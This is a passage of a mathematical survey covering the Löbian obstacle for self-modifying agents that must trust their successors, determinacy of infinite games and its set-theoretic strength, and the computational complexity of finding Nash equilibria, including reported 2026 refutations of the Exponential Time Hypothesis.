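The first result predates work on self-modifying agents. Łełyk and Walsh credit it to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved the negative result, which follows from a modified version of the argument about U. In an endless chain, for every n there is a proof in T_n that T_{n+1} is 2-consistent. This true statement has the form "for every x there is a y", so T₀ stays consistent when we add it, because T₀ is 2-consistent. The enlarged T₀ then proves that an endless chain exists, the one that starts at T₁. Basic arithmetic plus the claim that such a chain exists therefore proves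 its own consistency, so the claim must be false.

An endless chain with the full reflection principle is possible if the theories don't have to be true. Albert Visser built one in which all the theories are consistent, and Fallenstein reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain is also consistent but unsound. Suppose we use Fallenstein's condition about ZFC, but replace consistency with the full reflection principle, and then add the consistency of ZFC to every theory. PA can then prove that each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent. By the argument about U, the enlarged theories are inconsistent. So each original theory proves that ZFC is inconsistent, and an agent that used it would expect someone to find a contradiction in ZFC eventually.

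### Trust for an unspecified number of steps

*Parametric polymorphism*, another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proposals, lets all the agents use the same theory. In a simple version, the theory T_κ adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. For every formula φ it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent takes an action only if T_κ proves that the file will then be safe for κ steps. Suppose M₂ follows this rule. If κ > 0, M₁ can infer that the file will be safe for κ − 1 steps after M₂ takes over. M₁ checks separately that the handover step is also safe, so the total is κ steps. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. M₁ can therefore approve M₂, and M₂ can approve M₃ in the same way.

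The axioms are vacuously true for κ = 0. If they are true for κ = n, every theorem of T_κ holds for κ = n, so the axioms are also true for κ = n + 1. By induction, they are true for every natural number κ, so the file is safe for any number of steps.

The designer can draw this conclusion, but the agents cannot, since T_κ doesn't even prove that κ > 0. Every theorem of T_κ that does not mention κ is already a theorem of PA, because setting κ = 0 turns any model of PA into a model of T_κ. T_κ is therefore consistent if PA is, but it gives the agents no new unconditional guarantees. The method also requires a goal that divides into steps.

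### Reflection in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They used a description of HOL inside HOL, for which earlier work had proved soundness, meaning that every provable statement is true in every model. To get from "HOL proves φ" to φ, they also needed a model in which φ means the same as it does outside the model. Their software constructs such a model for a given φ and proves that the two meanings agree.

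The construction assumes a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* larger than HOL's type of individuals. This is an uncountable size that no set can reach through power sets of smaller sets, or through unions of fewer than that many smaller sets. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this is more than a model of HOL requires. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any proof of the reflection principle must assume something that HOL cannot prove.

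An agent that assumes one inaccessible cardinal gets one step of trust, because it can trust only proofs that don't assume any. An agent that assumes n + 1 inaccessible cardinals can trust proofs that assume n. Each step uses up one cardinal, so the trust again ends after finitely many steps.

To allow any number of updates, Fallenstein and Kumar use *model polymorphism*, which resembles parametric polymorphism. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v of an operating system, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The initial version installs v only if it receives a proof that, for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v). By reflection, L(t + 1) then implies Safe(t, v). Since installing v is one update, L(t + 1) also implies that the initial version is safe for t + 1 updates. This has the same form as the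 condition on v, so later versions can repeat the argument, even if they change the replacement mechanism.

The system's designers must assume L(t) for every t to conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates. Fallenstein and Kumar derive this assumption from the existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, a strongly inaccessible cardinal so large that the number of strongly inaccessible cardinals below it equals its own size. They note that this is much stronger than necessary, since one strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it is enough.

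Most of this strength is unnecessary if the replacement mechanism never changes. The system can then check that a new version contains the same mechanism, and require only a proof that the version is safe until the next replacement. The designers need to justify the proof checker and one reflection principle only once. Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker, instead requires a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could prove. This avoids the stronger assumptions but rules out a successor with a stronger theory.

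MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the implementation ran into difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not revealed, mostly because a HOL statement can apply to many types at once. The next goal was to develop toy models of agents in HOL.

### Acting on provability

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, starts with an easier case, in which an agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems. If the assistant reports a proof of A in the agent's own theory, the agent cannot conclude A until it has checked the proof line by line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

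Letting the agent act on "A is provable" wherever it may act on A may not cover every case. The agent might prove "A, or A is provable" without being able to prove either part. It might also prove that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all provable, without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)".

Weaver therefore adds a predicate for *assertible* statements, those with a perfect rational justification. One can infer from A that A is assertible, but the theory has no axiom for the converse. "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is or B is, and "for every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when every A(n) is. The theory doesn't assume excluded middle for statements about assertibility. It proves that all its theorems are assertible, because its axioms are and its rules of inference preserve assertibility. The agent may act on "A is assertible" wherever it may act on A, which solves both problems.

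A theorem that Weaver proves outside the agent's theory shows that this is safe if the underlying theory of arithmetic is true. In that case, the agent never proves a false arithmetical statement, or that such a statement is assertible. The axioms alone don't guarantee safety, since they would also hold if every statement were assertible. Consistency isn't enough either, because if the underlying theory is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the agent can prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. The agent can therefore trust its assistant only because its designer chose a true theory.

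Weaver thinks the problem is much harder when the successor acts on its own, because the agent must approve all of the successor's future judgments in advance. The proposed solution gives each agent M_i a constant κ_i, with κ_i = κ_{i+1} + 1. Agent M_i acts if it can prove that its action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible to depth κ_i, where depth 2 means "it is assertible that it is assertible". Each agent can then approve the next. But κ₁ must be larger than every ordinary natural number, since the constants decrease forever. Weaver doubts that the problem in its current form has a standard solution.

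### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem does not apply to some very weak theories. Pavel Pudlák showed that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if a program can list its axioms and it contains Robinson arithmetic, which has the basic rules for addition and multiplication but no induction. Dan Willard used self-referential axioms to construct theories that prove their own consistency but cannot prove that every number has a successor.

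*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov 2019) gives a more natural example. The theory can form any definable subset of a given set, and for each natural number it has an axiom that this number exists. It cannot prove that every number has a successor. Any finite list of its axioms has a finite model, and a proof uses only finitely many axioms, so no proof ends in a contradiction. To show that the theory can prove its own consistency, Pakhomov first carries out a version of this argument in a stronger theory of arithmetic and then transfers the result to the weak theory.

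This theory would be awkward for an agent because it cannot prove that every moment has a next one, or that any two sets have a Cartesian product. Its consistency proof is also less useful than one in PA would be. PA can show that if it proved a false statement of the form "this never happens", it could also refute the statement by checking the counterexample. In a weak theory this can fail, because the refutation may be too long for the theory to prove that it exists.

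No consistent theory T can trust itself about all such statements if it allows self-reference and can verify any given proof. Let φ be equivalent to "no number codes a proof of φ in T", and suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If T proved φ, then φ would be true, so T would not prove φ. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that it has no proof of φ. This statement is equivalent to φ, so T has now proved φ. By verifying that proof, T also proves that it has a proof of φ, which is a contradiction. The argument uses very little arithmetic, so weakening the theory doesn't remove the obstacle.

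An agent might instead assume that its theory is true without knowing which program lists the axioms. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) proves that a theory is untrue if it includes some mild axioms and states both its own truth and its own code, meaning the program that lists its axioms. Some true theories come close to this combination. But an agent that wants its successor to use the same theory normally has the code.

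### Consistency as a scheme

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA can prove its own consistency. The usual consistency sentence states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. In a non-standard model, that sentence also covers infinitely large numbers, which do not code actual proofs. Artemov therefore represents consistency as an infinite list of statements, each of which PA proves: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

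Artemov proves the whole list with a *selector proof*, an idea developed in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024). A selector proof consists of a program that produces a proof of the n-th statement for each n, and a PA proof that the program always succeeds. Here, the program takes any derivation in PA and defines truth for sentences no more complex than those in the derivation. It then proves that every line is true, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1.

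In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) explains why this doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem. More complex derivations require more of PA's axioms, and no finite number of axioms is enough for all of them. If a finite number were enough, PA would prove the usual consistency sentence, as Elijah Gadsby observed.

Artemov's result doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, although he concludes that formal systems face no intrinsic barrier to verifying themselves and that this removes a perceived obstacle for AI. M₁ has to approve M₂ before M₂ has found any proofs, so M₁ needs a single statement about all the proofs M₂ might find. The scheme only covers each proof separately, once M₁ has it, and M₁ could already check such a proof without the scheme.

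Another selector proof requires no insight into PA. Given n, the selector checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the calculation proves the n-th statement. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including the n-th statement. Weaver had used the same argument to show that provability of every instance doesn't yield the general statement. Artemov excludes such proofs by also requiring a meaningful informal argument, and replies that the usual approach needs a similar judgment about which sentence really expresses consistency.

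Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, determines which theories the method can prove consistent, without taking a side in this dispute. A theory T has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly if T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". PA therefore has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, so an agent that reasons in PA cannot use the method to approve a successor that reasons in this stronger theory. Selector proofs could be useful if the successor had to submit each proof before acting, or if the designer adopted a rule like Weaver's that lets the agent act on selector proofs.

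### Statistical trust

One objection to this line of work is that real agents don't need proofs. People trust calculators, colleagues and new software because of experience and testing. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent can be 99.9% confident that PA is consistent. If M₂ acts only on PA proofs and the goal is never to overwrite the file, the assumption that PA is consistent covers all of M₂'s actions, so the risk from relying on PA stays at 0.1% however many actions M₂ takes.

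Defenders of proof-based trust reply that other errors accumulate. If each replacement has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, a thousand replacements carry a risk of about 0.1%, but a billion make corruption almost certain. They doubt that testing or informal reasoning could make the risk per replacement small enough.

This reply is strongest when a system rewrites itself very often without supervision. If there are only a few replacements, people can inspect each version and correct mistakes, and a fixed replacement mechanism reduces what can go wrong. A formal proof also covers only the system as its designers described it, so it doesn't rule out faulty hardware or a wrong description of the goal.

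Probabilistic agents still need a reason to trust their successors' judgment. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong gave no positive result about such trust. They sketch several for agents that maximize expected utility. These results use versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. One assumption they make is that the agent knows its successor will choose the best action.

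*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption. If the agent's error about the successor's choice lowers expected utility by at most ε, then no self-modification looks better than keeping the current design by more than ε. Over many replacements, such errors could still add up. Stable trust requires the errors to shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across the modifications it considers, and the result doesn't guarantee this. Logical inductors come to trust their later beliefs in the limit, but the theorem that shows this gives no date by which an agent could safely hand over control.

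## Games of unlimited length that need strong set theory

The halting set is enough to compute a reflective oracle, the limiting beliefs of a logical inductor, or an equilibrium of any computable continuous game. Some theorems about games that never end need far more mathematical strength. The players in these games take turns, see every move and know the rules.

Player I chooses a number x₀, player II chooses x₁, player I chooses x₂, and so on forever. Player I wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a fixed set A, and player II wins otherwise. Strategies are deterministic, and a *winning strategy* wins whatever the opponent does. The players can't both have one, because they would both win if they played these strategies against each other. The game is *determined* if one of the players has a winning strategy.

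Every game of fixed finite length is determined. If each player moves once, either player I has a move that wins against every reply, or player II has a winning reply to every move. As Larson (2010) recounts in *A Brief History of Determinacy*, Stanisław Ulam pointed out that this is essentially a fact of logic, since each statement is the negation of the other. Longer games only add more alternations of "there is a move" and "for every reply". This argument does not work for games that never end.

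### A game in which neither player can force a win

In 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart used the axiom of choice to construct a game that is not determined. Suppose every move is 0 or 1, so that there are exactly as many strategies as real numbers. The axiom of choice lets us arrange both players' strategies in a transfinite list where each strategy has fewer strategies before it than there are real numbers.

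We go through the list of strategies and decide who wins which sequences. When we reach a strategy for player I, the sequences that can occur if player I follows it are as numerous as the real numbers, because player II can still move freely. We have assigned fewer sequences than that, so at least one of these is unassigned, and we let player II win it. Similarly, for each strategy of player II, we let player I win an unassigned sequence that can occur if player II follows it. Any sequences left at the end can go to either player. Every strategy loses at least once, so neither player has a winning strategy.

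The construction doesn't define the winning set. Martin (2020), in *Determinacy of Infinitely Long Games*, notes that all known proofs that undetermined games exist use the axiom of choice. In 1962 Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus proposed replacing that axiom with the assumption that all games of this type are determined. Their assumption is consistent with the other axioms of set theory if certain very large infinite sets exist.

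### Martin's theorem

Gale and Stewart also asked which games with a definable winning set are determined. They started with *open* games, in which player I can win only by reaching a position that guarantees the win whatever happens afterwards. If player I has no winning strategy at the start, player II can always move so that player I still has none. Player I then never reaches such a position, so player II wins. Every open game is therefore determined.

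The *Borel sets* are the sets we can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Open sets form level 1. A level-2 set is a countable union of complements of open sets, a level-3 set is a countable union of complements of level-2 sets, and so on through all the countable ordinals. For example, the set of sequences in which 1 appears only finitely often is at level 2. Conditions on limits and long-run averages also define Borel sets.

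In 1975 Donald A. Martin proved that every Borel game is determined. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (Manthe, 2025) gives a computer-checked version of the proof. The proof's main idea is to replace a game with one that has more complicated moves but ends sooner.

Suppose player II can win only by reaching a winning position. In the new game, player I's first move also includes a promise to make only certain moves later. Player II can reply either by naming a finite continuation that keeps this promise and leads to a win for player II, or by making a promise that guarantees a win for player I. Both players must then do what they have announced, so these two moves determine the winner. The proof also shows how to turn a winning strategy for the new game into one for the original game.

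A promise is a set of positions, so the new game's set of moves can be as large as the *power set* (the set of all subsets) of the old game's set of moves. More complicated Borel sets require repeating the construction, which leads to power sets of power sets, and so on through every countable ordinal.

### Why the large sets are necessary

Harvey Friedman had already shown in 1971 that no proof of Martin's theorem for games with number moves can avoid these enormous sets, even though the theorem is about sequences of numbers. According to *Long Borel Games* (2019), any proof must repeat the power set operation through arbitrarily large countable ordinals, and Martin's proof shows that this is enough. Since there are uncountably many countable ordinals, the theorem as a whole requires uncountably many repetitions.

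A simple game shows how determinacy can imply that complicated sets exist. In a game from Nemoto, MedSalem and Tanaka's *On weak determinacy of infinite binary games* (2006), player I asks a question by playing n zeros and then a one. For the halting problem, the question is whether program n ever stops. Player II answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and wins if the answer is correct or if player I plays zeros forever. Player I has no winning strategy, because every question has a correct answer. If the game is determined, player II therefore has a winning strategy, and the answers it gives define the halting set. Determinacy for games of this complexity is equivalent to ACA0.

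Friedman's games require much more complicated strategies. *Probability Measures and Effective Randomness* (2007) outlines the simplest case. Friedman stopped Gödel's construction of the constructible sets at the first stage that satisfies all the axioms of ZFC except the power set axiom. Some game at level 5 of the Borel hierarchy has no winning strategy among the sets built by that stage. ZFC without the power set axiom therefore doesn't prove that all level-5 games are determined. Martin later showed the same for level 4.

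Full second-order arithmetic has no power sets either, but it is much stronger than ACA0 because it includes every set of numbers that we can define by quantifying over numbers and sets of numbers. It proves that all level-3 games are determined. Montalbán and Shore (2012) showed in *The limits of determinacy in second‐order arithmetic* that, for each fixed n, it also proves determinacy for games whose winning sets combine n level-3 sets using "and", "or" and "not". It does not prove this for all n at once.

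*The Limits of Determinacy in Higher-Order Arithmetic* (Aguilera and Kouptchinsky, 2024) states the result in a form that explains why no single proof covers every n. As n grows, the proofs need set-existence axioms with more and more alternations of "for every set" and "there is a set", but a single proof uses only finitely many axioms. The paper also extends the analysis to higher Borel levels, where each additional level requires roughly one more power set.

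To prove Martin's theorem, it is enough to assume that the power set operation can be repeated along every countable well-ordering. The axioms of ZFC other than *replacement* don't guarantee this. They give the power set of the natural numbers, the power set of that, and so on, but they don't let us collect all of these into one set and continue. Replacement does, because it lets us replace each member of a set by another set and collect the results. Mathematicians often say that the theorem requires replacement, but Leinster (2021) argues in *Borel Determinacy Does Not Require Replacement* that this axiom is much stronger than necessary.

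The axiom of choice isn't necessary for games whose moves are numbers. As with Nash's theorem, Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem lets us remove it, if Gödel's construction starts from a set of numbers that codes the winning set.

### Equilibria that rest on determinacy

In the 1980s Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman studied infinite games in which any finite number of players take turns and the payoffs depend on the whole infinite sequence of moves. They used Martin's theorem to prove that if the payoffs are bounded Borel functions, then for every ε > 0 the game has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

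Martin's theorem gives every player a *value* at each position, which is the highest payoff the player can guarantee, up to an arbitrarily small error, if all the others cooperate against them. In the equilibrium, each player follows a strategy that secures almost this value from every position. If someone deviates, the others switch to a strategy that holds the deviator to little more than the value, so deviating gains at most ε.

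This equilibrium theorem is at least as strong as Martin's. Any two-player Borel game can be given payoffs of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. In a ½-Nash equilibrium without randomization, one player wins. The loser can't gain more than ½ by switching strategy, and winning would gain them 1, so the winner's strategy beats every strategy the loser could use and is a winning strategy. Proving the equilibrium theorem therefore also requires the repeated power sets.

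Martin later proved a related theorem about *Blackwell games*, in which two players move at the same time in every round. The games are zero-sum, and each player has finitely many actions and may randomize. If the payoff is a bounded Borel function of the infinite history, the game has a value v, meaning that for every ε > 0, player I can guarantee an expected payoff of at least v − ε, and player II can hold it to at most v + ε. Sudderth presents the theorem for games that also have a state, such as a position on a board, which can change at random after each round.

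The proof turns the simultaneous moves into alternating ones. Player I starts with a target payoff. In each round, player I assigns a number to every pair of actions so that the one-round game with these payoffs has a value no lower than the current target. Player II then chooses a pair, and its number becomes the next target. Player I wins if the actual payoff is at least the limit superior of the targets. By Martin's theorem, one player has a winning strategy. If it is player I, then player I can secure the original target on average by randomizing optimally in each one-round game. Otherwise, player II can hold the payoff to at most slightly more than that target.

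### Games with simpler goals

Much weaker axioms are enough for open games, and how weak they can be depends on the possible moves. The table compares open games with more complicated Borel games.

| Winning set | Possible moves | Axioms for determinacy |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 or 1 | WKL0 |
| Open | At most two legal numbers each turn | ACA0 |
| Open | Any number | ATR0 |
| Combination of n level-3 sets, for fixed n | Any number | Part of second-order arithmetic |
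| Level 4 | Any number | More than second-order arithmetic |
| Any Borel set | Any number | Power sets repeated through every countable ordinal |

ATR0, the fourth of the five theories in Simpson's textbook, lets one repeat arithmetical definitions along any well-ordering. John Steel proved in the 1970s that it is equivalent to the determinacy of open games. If any number is a legal move in such a game, player I may be certain to win with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. For example, player II's first move might determine how many more rounds the game lasts.

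If all moves are 0 or 1, then whenever player I can force a win in an open game, they can do so within some fixed number of moves, so a program can find the win by checking longer and longer finite games. If player I cannot force a win, player II can survive for any finite number of moves. Nemoto and colleagues arrange the finite parts of player II's surviving strategies in an infinite binary tree. By weak König's lemma, this tree has an infinite path, which is a winning strategy for player II.

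No program can always find a winning strategy for player II. Suppose player I's moves have no effect, and player II writes one bit per turn and loses once the string of bits leaves the tree of separating sequences. Player II can win by following an infinite path through the tree, but no such path is computable.

Nemoto and colleagues use another game to derive weak König's lemma from determinacy. Given an infinite binary tree, player I names a string, and player II chooses whether to continue it with 0 or 1. Player I then extends the other continuation within the tree, and player II must extend the chosen one at least as far. Player I has no winning strategy, because player II can always choose a continuation that extends at least as far as the other. If the tree had no path, every play would end after finitely many moves, and by determinacy player II would have a winning strategy. Following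 player II's choices from the empty string would then give a path, which is a contradiction.

In *Binary Choice Games and Arithmetical Comprehension*, Aguilera and Kouptchinsky (2025) adapt this game to trees in which each node has at most two successors, labeled with arbitrary numbers. This change of labels raises the strength to ACA0, as it does for weak König's lemma.

### Finite graphs and finite memory

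Programs can solve many endless games with finitely many positions. Suppose two players move a token along the arrows of a finite graph, and each position determines whose turn it is. The goal is *ω-regular* if a machine with a fixed, finite memory can monitor it, as with "every request eventually gets an answer". In 1969 J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber proved that if the goal is ω-regular, one player has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory, and a program can determine who wins and find such a strategy.

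For example, a server that must answer each of two clients infinitely often can alternate between them, using one bit of memory to record which one it answered last. Without memory, a server that always faces the same position would always answer the same client.

A later proof adds the contents of the memory to the graph's positions. One can then number the positions so that player I wins exactly if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. The winner of such a game needs no further memory and can follow a strategy that fixes one move at each position. There are only finitely many such strategies, so a program can test each one by checking whether the opponent can reach a cycle whose largest number makes the opponent win.

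### The effect of discounting

If players discount future rewards, finitely many moves determine the total payoff to within any ε > 0. Suppose the reward after each move is between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is δ. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, the t-th move, counting from 0, has weight (1 − δ)δ^t, and all moves after the first n have total weight δ^n.

For δ = 0.99, the first 459 moves determine the payoff to within 0.01, because 0.99^459 is about 0.0099. In a two-player zero-sum game, we can solve the 459-move game by working backwards from the end and let the players do anything after move 459. Each player is then within 0.01 of the best payoff they can guarantee in the infinite game. If there are finitely many moves at each turn and the rewards are rational, this is a finite calculation, and RCA0 proves that it works.

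The calculation may still be impractical, because with two possible moves each time there are 2^459 sequences of moves, or about 10^138. But if the rewards depend only on moves in a graph with 1,000 positions, the program can work backwards through the graph 459 times. With two moves per position, it evaluates fewer than a million moves. If the players are more patient, the program must look further ahead. For δ = 0.9999, the same accuracy requires looking about 46,000 moves ahead.

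Exact optimization in discounted games can require weak König's lemma, as in Peng and Peng's one-player game on a tree, where the penalties amount to a reward with a discount factor of 1/2. Weak König's lemma is also enough for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves at each turn. A program can compute the value of each position to any precision, so it can eventually detect any move that gives up some of this value. The strategies that never make such a move are the paths through an infinite binary tree. A program can find an exactly optimal strategy that needs no memory if the game is played on a finite graph with rational rewards and a rational discount factor.

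A long-run average, by contrast, doesn't depend on any finite number of opening moves, so looking ahead a fixed distance is not enough. Even so, proving that these games are determined doesn't require power sets. The condition that, for each number less than r, the average eventually stays above that number is the complement of a level-3 set, and second-order arithmetic proves that games with such conditions are determined. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1979 that players can optimize the long-run average without any memory on finite graphs with a reward for each move.

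## From existence proofs to programs that run

RCA0 proves that every continuous game with finitely many players has ε-Nash equilibria, so a program can find one by checking candidates until one qualifies. On a real computer, the search must also finish in a reasonable time. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some program solves it in *polynomial time*, which means at most n^c steps on inputs of size n, for some fixed c. A proof from weak axioms doesn't guarantee a polynomial-time search, because even primitive recursive searches can take far too long to be practical.

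### Following a line to its end

If only one door leads outside, the walk through rooms and doors used to prove Sperner's lemma is also an algorithm for finding a room with all three labels. But a fine subdivision has very many rooms, and the walk may pass through most of them.

The standard version of this problem replaces the rooms with all strings of m bits. Two small circuits, S and P, compute a successor and a predecessor for each string. We draw an arrow from x to a different string y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Each string has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form lines and loops. The string of all zeros has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. The task is to find the other end of that line, or either end of any other line. With m = 3, for example, the line might run through 000, 101, 011 and 110 while the other four strings form a loop, so the answer would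 be 110.

A solution always exists, because a line through finitely many strings must end. Each step is fast to compute, but a line of 100-bit strings can have almost 2^100 steps. At a billion steps per second, following a line that long would take about 40 trillion years.

In 1991 Christos Papadimitriou introduced *PPAD*, the class of problems that translate into this task in polynomial time. A problem in the class is *PPAD-complete* if every other problem in PPAD also translates into it. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) showed that Nash's reliance on Brouwer's theorem is inherent as far as running time is concerned. They proved that finding approximate equilibria of three-player games is PPAD-complete, and therefore as hard as finding approximate fixed points. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player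 games.

The proof builds games whose players do arithmetic with their probabilities. Suppose we want player v's probability of playing action 1, x_v, to equal player u's, x_u. We add a player w who prefers action 1 if x_u > x_v and action 0 if x_u < x_v, and we reward v for matching w. If x_u were greater than x_v in an equilibrium, w and v would both play 1, so x_v would be 1 and x_u could not be greater. If x_u were less than x_v, both would play 0, so x_v would be 0 and x_u could not be less. The two probabilities are therefore equal in every equilibrium. Similar groups of players can add, multiply and compare, so a network of them can compute a continuous map. If the network's outputs are also its inputs, every equilibrium gives a fixed point of the map.

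In reverse mathematics, Brouwer's theorem is stronger than Nash's theorem for finite games, but only for exact solutions. PPAD concerns approximate solutions, which RCA0 proves to exist in both cases.

Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems take more than polynomial time. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, which was still open when the Computational Complexity blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* appeared in November 2026. But if these problems are hard, no learning method can avoid the difficulty, because if simple players always approached a Nash equilibrium quickly, a program could simulate them to solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Correlated equilibria are easier to find, using linear programming or regret matching.

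### The size of the error

*Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts that Daskalakis and colleagues proved it is hard to find an approximate Nash equilibrium when the allowed error shrinks exponentially as the game grows. Chen, Deng and Teng extended this to errors that shrink only polynomially, such as 1/n for a game with n actions per player. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), the problem remains PPAD-hard even if small random errors change the payoffs, though games aren't necessarily hard to solve in practice.

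If ε is fixed, a method by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta is faster for two players. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and take any Nash equilibrium. Draw k actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy, and let each player choose uniformly from their own k draws. For any given action, the expected payoff against the opponent's sample differs from the expected payoff against the opponent's equilibrium strategy by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The two players have 2n actions in total, so if k is greater than 2 ln(4n)/ε², some samples keep every action's payoff within ε/2 of its original value. Every action in these samples was a best response in the original equilibrium, so it is now within ε of the best.

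A program can't sample from an equilibrium it hasn't found, but it can try every possible pair of samples, which takes n^(O(log n)) steps for fixed ε. This is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. The search can still be infeasible in practice. For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, the argument needs 1,659 draws per player, which gives more than 10^1,500 pairs to try.

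Finding strategies close to an exact equilibrium is a different problem, because strategies that leave players little to gain by changing strategy may be far from any exact equilibrium. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that, for three or more players, this problem is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. For example, √10 + √11 is about 6.4789 and √5 + √18 is about 6.4787, so telling which is larger takes four decimal places. At the time, nobody knew whether a polynomial number of digits is always enough for longer sums.

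### Lower bounds after October 2026

PPAD-completeness alone doesn't show whether the quasi-polynomial method is the best possible. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, used a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. Under this hypothesis, finding the end of a line takes at least 2^(n/(log n)^c) steps for some c, where n is the size of the circuits.

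Rubinstein turns circuits of size n into a two-player game with N actions per player, where N is roughly 2^√n. A program that could solve such games in N^((log N)^0.9) steps for every fixed ε would find the end of the line in about 2^(n^0.95) steps, which the hypothesis rules out. The same holds for any exponent below 1 in place of 0.9, so the quasi-polynomial method is close to the best possible if the hypothesis is true.

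The original Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has n variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions. Each condition names up to three variables with a value for each, and requires at least one of them to have its named value. The question is whether all the conditions can hold at once. Under the hypothesis, every program for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of its algorithm as roughly

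2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another refutation, found by an internal Claude model and checked with the proof assistant Lean.

At least one lower bound for equilibria assumed the refuted hypothesis. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* used it to rule out n^(o(log n))-step algorithms for finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff. Here o(log n) stands for any function that grows more slowly than log n.

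A slightly weaker bound probably survives. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that a hypothesis from 1990 is equivalent to 3-SAT having no algorithm with 2^(n^(1−δ)) steps for any δ > 0. The new algorithm doesn't refute this, because n log log n/√(log n) is larger than n^(1−δ) for all large n. They also prove that many old lower bounds follow from this hypothesis, with a small loss in the exponent. Their examples don't include equilibria, but their theorem seems to apply to reductions that turn a 3-SAT problem of size n into a game of size about 2^√n. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes how reductions of this size arise for approximate equilibria.

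The new algorithm does not refute Rubinstein's hypothesis either, but only because the hypothesis ignores logarithmic factors. We can write "x is an end of a line" as a 3-SAT problem with O(n) variables by adding one variable for each gate of the circuits. The new algorithm counts solutions, so a program can use it to find x one bit at a time. This takes 2^(o(n)) steps, which would refute a version of the hypothesis that required 2^(cn) steps. But the algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a factor of log n, and Rubinstein's version allows a reduction by any fixed power of log n. This argument does not seem to be in print.

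| Problem | Lower bound | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, ε = 1/n | More than polynomial time | Some problem in PPAD takes more than polynomial time | None |
| Two players, small fixed ε | Nearly n^(log n) steps | Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD | Assumption not refuted |
| Two players, small fixed ε, nearly the highest total payoff | About n^(log n) steps | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Assumption false, but a weaker bound probably survives |
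| n players, small fixed ε | A number of payoff look-ups exponential in n | None | None |

Rubinstein proved the last bound without any assumption, for algorithms that learn about the game only by looking up individual payoffs. Rubinstein also mentions similar unconditional bounds for algorithms that treat S and P as black boxes. A program that reads the circuits may be faster.

*Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) conjectures that even finding strategies from which almost all players can gain very little by deviating is PPAD-complete. If finding them takes exponential time, the quasi-polynomial method is essentially optimal. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a result of the kind conjectured, "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

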